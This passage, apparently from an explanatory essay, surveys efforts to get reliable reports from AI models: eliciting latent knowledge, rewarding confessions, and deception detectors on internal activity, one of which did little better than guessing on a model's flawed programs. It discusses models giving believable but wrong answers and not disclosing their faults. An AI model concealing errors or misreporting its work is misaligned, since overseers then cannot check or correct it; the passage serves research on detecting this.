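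The most direct remedy would be to ask the machine what happened. An owner who could rely on the answer to "Did you use soap?" would not need a better view of the sink. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named the problem of getting a reliable answer "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021, and Lang and colleagues describe it as unsolved. The machine's knowledge may not correspond to human concepts, so someone has to translate it. The owner also has to rate the answer, and an owner who can't check it will give higher ratings to whichever answer seems believable.

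Developers have tried to get around this by rewarding confessions separately from the task. Li and colleagues object that this depends on a model detecting its own faults and then disclosing them. Researchers can also look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues tried such a detector, which had worked almost perfectly on a model trained to write flawed programs. On their own model's wrong programs, it did little better than guessing. The model's internal activity may have contained information about the errors that the detector missed, or it may have contained none, in which case the model had nothing to disclose.
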